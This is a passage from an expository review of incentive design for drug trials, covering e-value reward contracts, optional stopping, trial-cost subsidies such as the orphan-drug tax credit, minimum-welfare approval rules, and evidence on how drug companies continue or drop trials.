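Bates and colleagues also replace approval or rejection with a reward that varies with the results. A regulator could, for instance, license a company to earn more from a drug the stronger its evidence was. Before the trial, the agent chooses a reward function $f$ from a menu and pays $C$. The trial then produces data $Z$, and he may earn up to $f(Z)$. To deter every agent who knows that his product is bad, the average of $f(Z)$ must be at most $C$ whenever the product is bad, so

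$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\!\left[\frac{f(Z)}{C}\right]\le 1.$$

An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 when the product is ineffective. Statisticians use e-values to measure evidence, and a larger e-value is stronger evidence against the claim that the product is ineffective. The reward functions that deter agents with ineffective products are therefore exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost of the trial.

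The likelihood ratio in the running example is an e-value. It is 2 after a success and 1/2 after a failure, and a bad product succeeds one time in three, so its average for a bad product is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If a test costs 10, the principal can pay 20 for a success and 5 for a failure. An agent with a bad product then receives 10 on average and gains nothing, while an agent with a good product receives 15 on average.

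Bates and colleagues prove that a menu gives the principal the best worst-case outcome if and only if it deters null agents. This result is weaker than it sounds, because in the worst case every product is bad and the most she can get is zero, which she would also get by offering no rewards. They have a better argument for the largest menu, which offers every e-value. If her benefit from a good product rises in proportion to the agent's reward, this menu is best for her because it attracts the most good agents and no bad ones.

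An agent whose market is worth at most $R$ will choose from this menu a reward that pays $R$ if his product passes a test that a bad product passes with probability $C/R$, and nothing otherwise. He selects Tetenov's break-even level himself, so the principal doesn't have to know $R$. But she has to enforce the cap on his earnings, which the FDA has no power to do. With a $10 million trial, a company with a $1 billion market could claim that its market was worth $100 million and get a test that a useless drug has a 10% chance of passing. If nobody stopped it from earning the full billion, it would expect to make $90 million from a useless drug.

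#### When the noise is unknown

The principal may also not know how noisy the results are. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a product with average effect $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The principal wants to know whether $\mu$ is positive and wants the agent to state the size of $\mu$ before the trial.

Likelihood-ratio rewards encourage the agent to exaggerate his product's effect. If the true effect and the standard deviation are both 1, he earns on average 2.7 times the cost of the trial by honestly claiming an effect of 1, 7.4 times by claiming 2, and 20 times by claiming 3. If he also reports the standard deviation, he can profit from a useless product. For example, if the true standard deviation is 1, he can claim an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and earn 1.55 times his cost on average.

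Ramdas's solution is to pay more when the result $x$ is closer to the agent's claim $m$ than to zero. With a trial cost of 10, one such reward is

$$10+5\left(e^{-(x-m)^2/2}-e^{-x^2/2}\right).$$

If the true effect is zero or negative, it is closer to zero than to any positive claim, so the agent loses on average. If the effect is positive, the agent does best by claiming its true size, however noisy his results are and even if he doesn't know the noise in advance. When the effect and standard deviation are both 1, claiming 1 earns a profit of 0.78 and claiming 2 earns nothing. But with a standard deviation of 5, the honest claim earns only 0.02, so Ramdas adds a second reward that grows with the evidence and doesn't depend on the claim.

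In another of his contracts, in which the agent reports the median effect, the principal could raise some payments without letting null agents profit, but agents would then exaggerate the effect. All these results also assume that the agent makes his claim and fixes the number of observations before seeing any data.

### An agent who can stop at any time

A test that deters null agents when the sample size is fixed may not deter them if they can choose when to stop. Suppose the agent in the running example pays 10 to enter and earns 100 from approval. If he must run ten tests and needs at least two more successes than failures at the end, a bad product passes 7.7% of the time, so a null agent stays out. If he can stop as soon as he is two successes ahead, a bad product passes 25% of the time, and a null agent expects a profit of 15.

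Chugg and colleagues extend the reward contracts to this setting. The principal announces an entry cost $C$, a menu of rewards that change as results arrive, and a rule for when, if ever, she will end the trial. The agent pays $C$, chooses a reward from the menu and can leave after any test. Some rewards also let him decide before each test how much to stake on a success.

Under a deferred schedule, which suits a single decision such as a grant or an approval, the agent receives one payment when testing ends. The amount can rise and fall with the evidence until then. The contract deters null agents if and only if the reward divided by $C$ is an e-process, meaning that it is an e-value no matter when the agent chooses to stop.

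The running likelihood ratio is an e-process. It equals $2^k$ at a net score of $k$, so a contract with an entry cost of 10 pays $10\times2^k$ if the agent stops there. An agent with an ineffective product who waits for two net successes receives 40 with probability 1/4, so his average payment is 10, the same as his entry cost. No other stopping plan gives him a higher average.

#### Payments he can keep

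Under an incremental schedule, the agent receives money along the way and never has to return it. A regulator might let a company sell a drug to a few patients after early results and to more patients later. The total paid can only rise, so the contract deters null agents if and only if their expected total payment from never stopping is at most $C$.

The principal can't simply pay for the strongest evidence reached so far. In the running example, a bad product reaches a likelihood ratio of $2^k$ with probability $1/2^k$. If she paid 10 times the highest ratio, each further doubling would add 5 to a null agent's expected payment, which would grow without limit.

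She can instead choose a few milestones and pay a fixed amount the first time the evidence reaches each one. Ville's inequality says that an e-process reaches a level $a$ with probability at most $1/a$ if the product is bad. A payment of $r_j$ at level $a_j$ therefore costs at most $r_j/a_j$ when she is dealing with a null agent, and the payments deter him if

$$\sum_j\frac{r_j}{a_j}\le C.$$

With an entry cost of 10, she can afford these payments:

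| Evidence level | Payment | Highest chance that a null agent reaches it | Most it can cost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 80 | 1 in 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 400 | 1 in 100 | 4 |

The costs add up to 10. In the running example the ratio moves in powers of 2, so it has to reach 32 for the middle payment and 128 for the last. A null agent receives only 7.6 on average. An agent with a good product eventually reaches the last milestone, after an average of 21 tests, and earns 488.

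This large gap between good and bad products attracts agents who have very little confidence in their products. If further tests are free, even an agent who thinks his product has a 0.5% chance of being good will enter. The contract deters almost no one except agents who know their product is bad.

Chugg and colleagues also allow payments that rise continuously with the highest evidence $y$. The principal pays $C$ times a non-decreasing function $A(y)$ that satisfies

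$$\int_1^\infty\frac{A(y)}{y^2}\,dy\le1.$$

One choice is $\sqrt y-1$. With an entry cost of 10, it pays nothing at the start and a total of 90 by the time the evidence reaches 100. Another is $\tfrac12\sqrt y$, which returns 5 after the first test whatever the result and has paid a total of 50 when the evidence reaches 100. A deferred contract pays 1,000 to an agent who stops at 100, but he loses the money if he continues and the evidence falls.

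### When the agent takes his reward

With incremental payments and no cost per test, the agent never has a reason to leave, but with a deferred payment he has to decide when to stop. Chugg and colleagues assume that he values a reward by its logarithm and discounts it by a factor $\delta$ for every test he waits. His best rule is then to stop when the reward first reaches a fixed level.

If each result multiplies the evidence by a random factor $F$, they approximate this level by finding the number $\rho$ that satisfies

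$$\mathbb{E}[F^{\rho}]=\frac1\delta$$

and stopping when the reward reaches $e^{1/\rho}$. For a good product in the running example, $F$ is 2 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3. Measure rewards in multiples of the entry cost, and suppose that each test's delay costs the agent 10%. Then $\rho$ is 0.35 and the level is 17.5. Since the reward moves in powers of 2, he stops at 32, after five net successes.

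Under the exact rule, he stops when the log of the reward reaches a threshold. That threshold is the average highest value the log would reach if testing started from an even score and had a 10% chance of ending before each new test. It equals 3.65 net successes, so he should stop at four. The approximation lowers his expected utility by about 2%.

The level is very sensitive to the agent's patience. If he loses 2% to each delay instead of 10%, he holds out for 18 net successes and a reward of 262,144 times the entry cost. No principal could pay that, so she would need to use her own right to end the trial. The level also depends on what reward he regards as worthless, which in these examples is one equal to the entry cost. If that amount were a tenth of the entry cost, the agent who loses 10% to each delay would stop at a single net success.

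The agent may also choose how boldly to bet on his product. Chugg and colleagues simulate a product that succeeds 70% of the time against a standard of 50%. Betting to maximise the average growth of the log evidence earns at least 98% of the best possible value when the delay from each test reduces the value of later payments by 0.5%. When the reduction is 10% and most of the money is paid at the last milestone, the agent does better to gamble on reaching that milestone quickly. The same strategy then earns only 63% of the best possible value, while a bolder bet based on $\rho$ earns 87%.

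Delay can also deter agents with good products. With this kind of betting reward and incremental payments, an agent whose product succeeds 52% of the time against a standard of 50% can't make a profit if the delay from each test costs about 4% or more.

### Charging for each round

The entry cost in this contract represents the cost of setting up the trial. The rewards aren't adjusted for the cost of each further test, which comes out of the agent's profit. These testing costs make the contract even less attractive to null agents, but they also discourage good ones. Suppose an agent pays 10 to enter and expects to spend 40 more on tests. The principal's milestone budget is still 10. She can't add the other 40 at the start, because a null agent could collect an early payment and leave before spending the 40.

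An earlier contract by Bates and colleagues adds each cost as the agent pays it. He starts round $t$ with a licence worth $L_{t-1}$, may withdraw an amount $P_t$, and pays $C_t$ for another round of testing. He then chooses an e-value $f_t$, and the results $Z_t$ change the licence to

$$L_t=(L_{t-1}+C_t-P_t)\,f_t(Z_t).$$

If each round costs 10 and he uses the likelihood ratio from the running example, a success in the first round brings the licence to 20. If he withdraws nothing and the second test fails, the licence falls to (20 + 10)/2 = 15, and he has spent 20 in total.

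This contract needs a limit on the number of rounds. Suppose a null agent chooses a reward that triples his stake after a success and loses it after a failure. Each round is a fair bet, since his product succeeds one time in three. If he could borrow and play without limit, he could keep playing until he was ahead, which is certain to happen eventually. Bates and colleagues therefore fix the maximum number of rounds in advance. Chugg and colleagues observe that a limit on the agent's total spending would also solve the problem. Their own contract avoids the problem by charging him only once, so he can never lose more than the entry cost.

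A good agent can save money by paying for data one round at a time. Bates and colleagues simulate one who can run up to five rounds at 0.1 each and another who must buy all the data at once for 0.5. In their main example, both almost always reach the largest possible reward, but the first usually needs fewer than five rounds and so spends less than 0.5.

### Good agents who test too little

Keeping null agents out doesn't ensure that the others collect enough evidence. Suppose that in the running example each test costs 0.01 and approval is worth 0.1 to the agent. If the principal approves at two net successes, an agent who knows his product is bad expects a small loss and stays out. An agent who starts from the usual odds of 1 to 2 enters, but he quits at one net failure. He runs 1.9 tests on average, compared with 9.6 under Wald's rule. He abandons 43% of good products, and one in three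 of the products he gets approved is bad. The principal's expected gain is 0.095, compared with 0.275 under Wald's rule before test costs.

If the principal requires one net success, agents with ineffective products will start testing. She can't fix this with a stricter standard, because the agent won't start testing if she requires three.

Rewards that grow with the evidence give an agent with a good product more reason to keep testing. In the running example, every test costs the same, but each one multiplies a good product's average likelihood ratio by 1.5. Bates and colleagues conclude that an agent who knows his product is good will either stay out or collect enough data to earn nearly everything his market offers. How much he tests then depends on his market and his patience, which don't indicate how much evidence the principal's decision requires. The agent who stopped at four net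 successes and the one who held out for 18 had the same product and contract, while Wald's decision-maker would have stopped at five.

The principal could pay part of the agent's testing costs, but this would also make testing cheaper for agents with ineffective products. If she refunded half the price of each test in the example, an agent with an ineffective product would find it worth trying for two net successes. She would have to raise the standard along with the subsidy.

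## Subsidies for trial costs and minimum-welfare rules

The United States has paid part of the cost of some drug trials since 1983. The Orphan Drug Act gave companies a tax credit for half of what they spent on clinical trials for rare diseases. They could also deduct the other half from their taxable income, and *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* puts the combined saving at about 70% of trial costs.

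The credit doesn't depend on approval. A company qualifies once the FDA accepts that the disease is rare enough, and it can claim for trials that fail. If the credit exceeds the tax the company owes, the company can carry the rest forward, so a start-up without any sales gains only if it later makes a profit.

### What the orphan-drug credit did

Few companies responded at first. To qualify, they had to show that the drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the most important fix in the following years was a clearer definition of a rare disease. Since 1984 the law has covered any disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

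Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, compares rare diseases with diseases slightly too common to qualify, before and after the Act. He estimates that the Act raised the number of new trials per year for long-established rare diseases by 68%. For the rarest diseases, the increase lasted only a few years, probably while companies tested drugs they had already developed and shelved. The published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), suggests that the increase didn't last because a tax credit lowers the cost of a trial but adds nothing to a small market's revenue.

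The 68% is the effect of the whole Act, which also gave seven years of exclusive marketing rights. Yin regards these rights as worth little to drugs that already had patents, and so attributes the effect mainly to the credit.

Companies also qualified with drugs for common diseases by defining a subgroup of patients small enough to count as a rare disease, winning approval for that subgroup, and relying on doctors to prescribe the drug more widely. Yin found this pattern mostly where the full disease affected slightly more than 200,000 people, and doctors prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the approved subgroup could explain. He attributes about a quarter of the trials that the Act generated to this practice. At least a tenth would have taken place anyway under another label.

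BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017) reported that the Treasury expected the yearly cost of the orphan drug tax credit to rise from $2.3 billion to $15.3 billion within a decade. In 2017 Congress halved the credit's rate to 25%, for an estimated saving of $32.5 billion over ten years, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Drug developers quoted in BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected little harm, because they could still charge high prices for orphan drugs. Yang's master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (2022), found that the cut was associated with fewer drugs in development, but this is weak evidence of the credit's own effect.

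### Repaying costs only on approval

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, study a subsidy for trial costs. The principal announces a fraction $\varepsilon$ before testing begins. If she approves the product, she repays the agent that fraction of everything he has spent on trials. If he quits or runs out of trials, she repays nothing.

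The agent runs up to a fixed number of trials and chooses the size of each one after seeing the results of the last. Everyone sees the results. The product has an unknown success rate, such as the share of patients it cures, and the principal wants it to be at least as high as a benchmark $\theta$. After each trial she multiplies the evidence so far by a new e-value, the measure of evidence that bounds false approvals however the agent chooses to stop. For $X$ successes among $n$ patients it is

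$$\exp\bigl(X-n\log(1+\theta(e-1))\bigr).$$

With a benchmark of 50%, each success multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and each failure by 0.54. A product that cures exactly half its patients therefore leaves the evidence unchanged on average. The principal approves when the evidence reaches 20, and a product below the benchmark has at most a 5% chance of reaching that level. The 5% limit still holds if a subsidy persuades the agent to run more trials.

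#### Why past spending matters

If the agent wins approval, the subsidy refunds part of what he has spent on trials, so approval becomes worth more to him as he spends more. After he has spent 40 under a 50% subsidy, approval is worth 20 more to him than it was at the start. Wald's decision-maker, by contrast, could ignore her past spending because she could never recover it.

Suppose an agent gains 100 from approval and is considering one last test that costs 10. The table shows the lowest chance of approval at which he would run the test.

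| Already spent | No subsidy | Half of all costs repaid on approval | Half of each test repaid at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 40 | 10% | 8.0% | 5% |
| 400 | 10% | 3.3% | 5% |

Immediate repayment halves the cost of every test, and past spending doesn't affect the agent's decision to keep testing. Repayment on approval barely helps an agent who has just begun, but it gives one who has already spent a lot a strong incentive to continue.

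The same thing happens in the running example, with an approval benefit of 0.5 and no discounting. Suppose approval requires five net successes. Without a subsidy, the agent quits at two net failures. If the principal promises to repay half his costs on approval, he quits at two net failures if he has run two or four tests, but continues if he has run six or more. His belief is 1/9 in every case, so it no longer determines by itself what he does.

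#### The agent's calculation

Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore add the cumulative sampling cost $C$ to the things the agent has to keep track of. Let $b$ be his belief, now a distribution over all possible success rates, and $B$ his approval benefit. If he has reached trial $t$, his position is worth

$$V_t(b,C)=\max\Bigl\{0,\;\max_n\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[W-c(n)\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $c(n)$ is the cost of a trial with $n$ patients and

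$$W=\begin{cases}B+\varepsilon\,\bigl(C+c(n)\bigr)&\text{if the results bring approval,}\\[2pt] V_{t+1}\bigl(b',\,C+c(n)\bigr)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The zero is the value of quitting. $V$ is also zero after the last permitted trial, so a computer can start there and work backwards, trying every trial size at every possible combination of successes and failures. The paper proves that the agent's position improves with more successes, fewer failures and more money already spent. For any given number of successes, trial date and past cost, he quits once the number of failures exceeds a threshold.

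If each trial has a fixed cost and a constant price per patient, the numbers of trials and patients determine $C$, so the program doesn't have to store $C$ separately. With four trials of up to 200 patients, one calculation takes about 2.4 seconds.

#### Finding the best subsidy

Suppose the agent follows a fixed plan whatever the subsidy. His expected payoff is then

$$V^0+\varepsilon A,$$

where $V^0$ is what the plan earns without a subsidy, and $A$ is its average spending, counting only the runs that end in approval. Each plan is a straight line in $\varepsilon$, and the agent picks the plan whose line is highest. His best payoff therefore follows the upper edge of a set of lines, which is piecewise linear and convex.

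The claim in the paper's abstract is that the principal's payoff is convex in the subsidy, but the proof is about the agent's payoff. The difference matters because a convex function on an interval is always highest at one of the ends, so a principal with a convex payoff would do best with either no subsidy or the largest one allowed.

Her payoff actually looks like the edge of a saw. While the agent keeps to one plan, a higher subsidy only costs her more, so her payoff falls in a straight line. It can jump when he changes his plan. The best subsidy is therefore always one at which a new plan has just become worthwhile, or zero. In the running example:

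| Subsidy | Agent at two net failures | Chance of approval | Average subsidy paid | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | quits | 26.8% | 0 | 0.236 |
| 49.8% | continues after six tests or more | 28.3% | 0.017 | 0.232 |
| 55.0% | continues after four tests or more | 29.1% | 0.020 | 0.237 |
| 61.4% | always continues | 31.1% | 0.024 | 0.250 |
| 90% | always continues | 31.1% | 0.035 | 0.239 |

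A subsidy of 49.8% is worse for the principal than none, since most of the money goes to agents who would have reached approval without it. She does best with a subsidy of 61.4%.

To find the best subsidy without trying them all, Artola Velasco and colleagues first compute the agent's best plan at no subsidy and at the maximum. They then find the subsidy at which these two plans give him the same payoff, and solve his problem there. If no other plan gives him more, he switches between the two plans at that subsidy. If another plan does, they repeat the search between the new plan and each of the first two. Once they have found every switching point, they compare the principal's payoff at each.

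#### Repayment on approval against repayment test by test

A principal who wants to keep a discouraged agent testing would do better to refund part of the cost of each test than to make a promise that depends on approval. In the running example, an immediate refund of 17.4% on every test also makes the agent continue at two net failures, and it leaves the principal with 0.258 instead of 0.250. At two net failures, the agent has only a 6% chance of winning approval before the next failure makes him quit, so a promise that depends on approval has to be very generous to keep him testing. The principal must then keep that promise in every other case that ends in approval.

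When some agents know that their product is bad, repaying trial costs only on approval is much safer than repaying them regardless of the outcome. For a trial that costs 10 and an approval worth 100, Tetenov's break-even level is 10%. Repaying half the cost on approval lowers it only to 9.5%. Repaying half regardless of the outcome lowers it to 5%, so the principal needs a test twice as strict. Artola Velasco and colleagues call repayment on approval natural and widely used, but the orphan-drug credit does not depend on approval.

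### The antibiotic simulations

New antibiotics earn little because treatments are short and doctors hold the best drugs in reserve. Artola Velasco and colleagues use published estimates of $240 million in sales for an approved antibiotic, $48.9 million in fixed costs per trial and $66,000 in costs per patient. Approval is worth $2 billion to society. The simulated drug cures 65% of patients, compared with a benchmark of 50%, but the agent initially considers every cure rate equally likely.

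The best subsidy is 10.8% of the trial's cost. The agent then starts with a trial of 79 patients, which costs $54.1 million and brings approval if at least 52 of them recover. If the trial succeeds, the principal repays $5.8 million. Compared with no subsidy, the agent is about 22% less likely to quit, and society gains about 5.5%.

The gain of over 35% in the paper's abstract is relative to a different baseline, a single trial of up to 800 patients with the best subsidy for that design. The gain over a single trial without a subsidy is 50% to 60%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from letting the agent test in stages, which Wald would have recommended even without a subsidy.

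The best subsidy also depends heavily on things the principal may not know:

| Change to the simulation | Best subsidy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| Trials cost $100 million plus $100,000 per patient | 55.1% |
| Approval is worth $5 billion to the agent | 0 |
| Agent expects a cure rate of 40% on average | about 40% |
| Agent expects a cure rate of 80% on average | 0 |
| Agent is already nearly sure of the true 65% | 23.4% |

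An agent slightly more pessimistic than the one who expects 40% won't run a trial at any subsidy the principal allows. In the simulations, the principal knows exactly what the agent believes. The method can also work with her best guess about his belief, but she must know his costs and his benefit from approval.

The model has two features a regulator might not want, one favouring approval and the other working against it. First, society receives the same $2 billion from every approved drug, good or bad, so only the 5% limit protects against false approvals. Second, the e-value is poor at recognising modest improvements. With a benchmark of 50%, the evidence tends to grow only if the drug cures more than 62% of patients. A drug that cures 60% will probably fail, and larger trials make its failure more likely. The authors describe another e-value that avoids this problem, and they expect their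 results to carry over to it but haven't proved it.

### A minimum for expected welfare

Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, start from the objection that a regulator can't base her rules on a company's costs. The company could overstate its trial costs to get a smaller trial accepted, and the law often requires her to treat all companies alike. Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose a rule that uses no payments and no information about costs.

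The agent submits a complete trial design, including the rule for when he will stop sampling. The principal calculates her expected gain from the decision she will make at the end, and accepts any design for which it is at least $V_0$. A natural choice of $V_0$ is her expected gain from a conventional trial of fixed size. The agent pays all the trial costs and chooses the acceptable design he prefers.

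Without the minimum he would stop as soon as the principal was indifferent, as in the models of persuasion. With it, he behaves as if he were maximising

$$B\times P(\text{approval})+\lambda\times(\text{principal's expected gain})-\text{expected cost}.$$

The agent puts weight $\lambda$ on the principal's gain, and a higher minimum raises this weight. He acts much like an agent who owns a share of the decision's value, as in the earliest contracts, but he pays nothing for approval. He therefore remains biased, and the rule only limits how much harm his bias can do.

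#### The same welfare at a lower cost to the agent

In the running example, under the fixed standard of five net successes, the principal's expected payoff is 0.236 and the agent's is 0.064. If she instead accepts any design worth at least 0.236 to her, his best choice is to ask for approval at three net successes and give up at four net failures. Her expected payoff stays at 0.236, and his rises to 0.107.

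The odds are even at one net success. Because of his bias, he stops two steps above that point or five steps below it, whereas Wald's decision-maker stopped four steps away on either side.

But the agent has to carry out the design he submitted. At three net failures he would rather quit, because going on to four would lose him 0.013 on average. If he quits, the principal gets 0.222 instead of 0.236. Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume that he can commit to the design, whereas McClellan's agent can leave at any time, as drug companies can.

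#### Dividing the patients

In the full model, the agent compares a treatment with a control, and the difference between them can take any value. The principal and the agent start from the same normal prior, and every patient costs the same. The agent decides how many patients to put in each group as well as when to stop.

If outcomes have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ under the treatment and $\sigma_0$ under the control, the treatment group should receive the fraction

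$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_0}$$

of the patients. Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation. When outcomes vary twice as much under the treatment, 200 of 300 patients should receive it. An equal split would need about 333 patients to measure the difference as precisely.

The principal and the agent disagree about when to approve, but neither gains from a less precise measurement at the same price. Adusumilli and Vemulapati prove that the Neyman allocation is best whatever the agent's benefit and costs are. Their main theorem assumes that prior uncertainty about each group's average is proportional to the variability of the group's outcomes. If it isn't, the agent should first sample only one group and then switch to the Neyman allocation.

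#### A threshold that falls to zero

The agent stops when the estimated difference rises to an upper threshold or falls to a lower one. Both thresholds move towards zero as the trial goes on, as they did for the decision-maker in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, who didn't know how much her options differed.

Because the agent gets a fixed benefit from approval, the upper threshold is closer to zero than the lower one, and it reaches zero at a finite date. From then on, any estimate above zero is enough for approval, and the agent again stops where the principal is indifferent.

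Only the fixed part of the agent's benefit makes the thresholds asymmetric. If his profit rose in proportion to how well the treatment worked, they would be symmetric. For a given $\lambda$, it also doesn't matter whether the principal worries more about approving bad treatments or rejecting good ones.

### Where the 48 per cent comes from

Adusumilli and Vemulapati calibrate the model to clinical trials, taking the prior from the effects found in a large database of past trials. The conventional trial has 300 patients, the median for the last stage of testing, at $41,000 each. The flexible design gives the principal the same expected gain with an average of about 156 patients, 48% fewer, which saves the company almost $6 million. About 86% of simulated trials end before the 300th patient, and the approval threshold reaches zero at about the 530th.

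The approval benefit is the least well-supported number in the calibration. An earlier estimate put the value of an approved drug at $802 million, but part of that depends on how well the drug works. To isolate the fixed part, the authors divide by the square root of 300 and get $46.3 million. They base this division on how their approximation scales with sample size, and no data on drug profits support it.

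| Fixed benefit from approval | Average sample compared with 300 patients |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% smaller |
| $46.3 million | 48% smaller |
| $802 million | larger |

With the largest benefit, 70% of trials still stop early, but the agent keeps the unpromising ones going so long that the average exceeds 300. The authors consider this case implausible. The saving is greatest when the agent has no bias, so it comes from stopping early when the evidence is clear.

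The principal could take the saving for herself by raising the minimum until the average trial again had 300 patients, but her expected gain would then rise by only 3.2%. Fixed trials of this size mainly burden the companies that pay for them.

### What each scheme has to know, and how to cheat it

| | Orphan-drug credit | Subsidy on approval | Minimum welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the principal must know | Trial expenses and the number of patients | The agent's costs and approval benefit, and his likely belief | The prior and how much outcomes vary |
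| Who pays for a failed trial | Agent and taxpayer | Agent | Agent |
| Who pays for a successful trial | Agent and taxpayer | Agent and principal | Agent |
| Main ways to cheat | Dividing up a disease, inflating expenses | Inflating costs | Overstating the prior, abandoning the design |

A subsidy gives the agent no reason to waste money, since he gets back only part of each dollar he spends, but it can give him a reason to report costs he never incurred. Under the orphan-drug credit, a company can profit from a false expense even if the drug fails. The approval subsidy pays only if the drug succeeds, so a company can't profit from it by running hopeless trials and inflating their costs.

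A second weakness of the approval subsidy is that the principal also uses the costs to choose the rate. In the antibiotic simulations, the best subsidy was 10.8% at the estimated costs and 55.1% at roughly double those costs. If the agent persuaded her that the higher figures were true, she would put the cost of his first trial of 79 patients at $107.9 million and repay $59.5 million on approval, which is more than the $54.1 million the trial really cost him. She can limit this overpayment by paying a standard amount per trial and per patient, since she would then need only a patient count and not the agent's invoices. She would still have to get the standard amounts from a source other than the companies that receive them.

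Under the minimum-welfare rule, the agent gains nothing by lying about costs, because the principal never uses them, but he can gain by lying about the prior. Suppose she demands 0.236 in the running example and assumes prior odds of 1 to 2, but his laboratory work has left him with odds of 1 to 4. If he admits this, no design can meet her demand, because even perfect knowledge of the product would be worth only 0.2. If he keeps quiet, she accepts the design with approval at three net successes, although it is really worth 0.094 to her.

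Adusumilli and Vemulapati answer that the prior can come from data. In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA suggests using earlier trials of the same drug or similar ones, and companies must disclose what they know before the final stage of testing. This should work best for a new drug in a familiar class. When a drug is unlike earlier ones, there are few past trials to use, so the principal depends most on what the company tells her.

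## What trial records and laboratory experiments show

The simulated companies behind these estimates keep testing for exactly as long as it is profitable. Economists have compared some of this behaviour with records of real drug trials and with laboratory experiments. Most of their studies cover how companies act under existing rules, so they can show, for example, that companies drop drugs after poor results, but not whether a subsidy or a falling standard would serve the regulator best. To test a contract, researchers have to change the rules and compare the outcomes.

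Early quitting is the hardest prediction to check, because a good drug that its maker abandons looks like a bad one in the records. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) covers 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing and had reliable records. Companies had submitted only 16.7% of them to the FDA. This low share doesn't show that companies quit too early, since even Wald's decision-maker abandons 69% of products in the running example. Researchers have learned more by comparing how different kinds of companies respond to their results.

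### Companies that persist with weak drugs

In the approval models, the company both pays for the trials and decides when to stop, but in a real company the managers decide and the shareholders pay. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, argue that managers with only one or two drugs are reluctant to drop one because the company might not survive without it. Suppose the next trial costs 20 and success is worth 100. The shareholders want to go ahead if the chance of success is at least 20%. A manager who places an extra value of 10 on continuing the project goes ahead if the chance is at least 10%. The managers of a large company choose among many drugs, so they lose little by dropping one.

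Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human testing between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials are large and usually come before an application for approval. The table separates established companies from small ones, which had yearly revenues of no more than $30 million, and divides the small ones by whether they held at least $30 million in cash. The last row follows from the other figures.

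| | Established | Small, little cash | Small, ample cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Went on to Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Of those, went on to Phase III within three years | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Share of all the drugs that reached Phase III this way | 16% | 13% | 2% |

The small companies' Phase II results were also worse. Tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% at established companies. Among the small companies with ample cash, the rate was only 4%.

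The prospect of bigger payoffs doesn't seem to explain why small companies' continuation rates differ. The gap stays the same after Guedj and Scharfstein account for each drug's novelty and market size. Small companies' drugs also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year on the market against $99.7 million for larger companies' drugs, although only seven of the small companies' drugs reached the market. Inexperience in running trials could also explain poor results, but not why small companies with more cash did worse than those with less.

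The last row of the table is a problem for their account. If the cash-rich companies had started with equally good drugs and only continued with more of the weak ones, the share of their drugs reaching Phase III should have been at least as large as other companies'. Only one in 41 did. They probably started with weaker drugs as well, perhaps because small companies raise the most money when investors are least selective. With so few drugs, chance could also explain part of the gap.

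*A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyses more than 3,000 research projects from 1980 to 1994, points out that established companies consider how profitable the market looks, as well as scientific promise, when they choose which compounds to advance. A large company may therefore drop a promising drug that a small one would have kept.

These findings fit the models' prediction that an agent who doesn't pay for his tests is slow to quit. Whether his persistence does harm depends on the principal. Shareholders lose money on hopeless trials, but a regulator who pays nothing gets more evidence, and her approval standard still protects her from bad drugs. But if she offered a subsidy to prevent early quitting, she would waste it on a cash-rich company that didn't intend to quit.

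### Selection or concealment

When companies continue only with their more promising drugs, their later trials look suspiciously successful. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 results from 4,977 trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In industry-sponsored trials, 45.7% of the main results were statistically significant at the 5% level in Phase II and 70.6% in Phase III. In trials run by universities, governments and other non-commercial sponsors, the share was about 35% in both phases.

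The share of significant results can be much larger in Phase III than in Phase II even if companies report every result honestly, because they choose which drugs to keep testing. Suppose 40% of Phase II results are significant, and companies continue to Phase III after half of those results and a fifth of the others. If every drug then repeats its Phase II result, 62.5% of the Phase III results will be significant.

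Adda and colleagues measured how much of the real increase comes from this kind of selection. They matched Phase II trials with later Phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition, and estimated how the chance of continuing to Phase III depended on the Phase II result. They then weighted each Phase II result by that chance and calculated what share of Phase III results should have been significant.

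| Percentage points | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in significant results from Phase II to Phase III | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Explained by selective continuation | 18.5 | 7.4 |
| Unexplained | 3.4 | 18.4 |

Companies of every size were more likely to continue after a good result, as the models predict. Smaller companies were less selective, as Guedj and Scharfstein also found, so more of their increase remains unexplained.

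The calculation assumes that a drug does about as well in Phase III as it did in Phase II. A good Phase II result is partly luck, so selection should explain less than the table shows. But Phase III trials enrol more patients, which makes a real effect easier to detect. If the smaller companies run especially small Phase II trials, the increase in patients could account for some of the unexplained 18.4 points.

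Smaller companies' Phase III trials also show a more direct sign of concealment. The number of results jumps at the 5% significance threshold and stays high beyond it. If companies had been adjusting results that narrowly missed the threshold, there would be a cluster just past it, and Adda and colleagues found none. The jump looks more like the effect of companies leaving unsuccessful results out of the registry.

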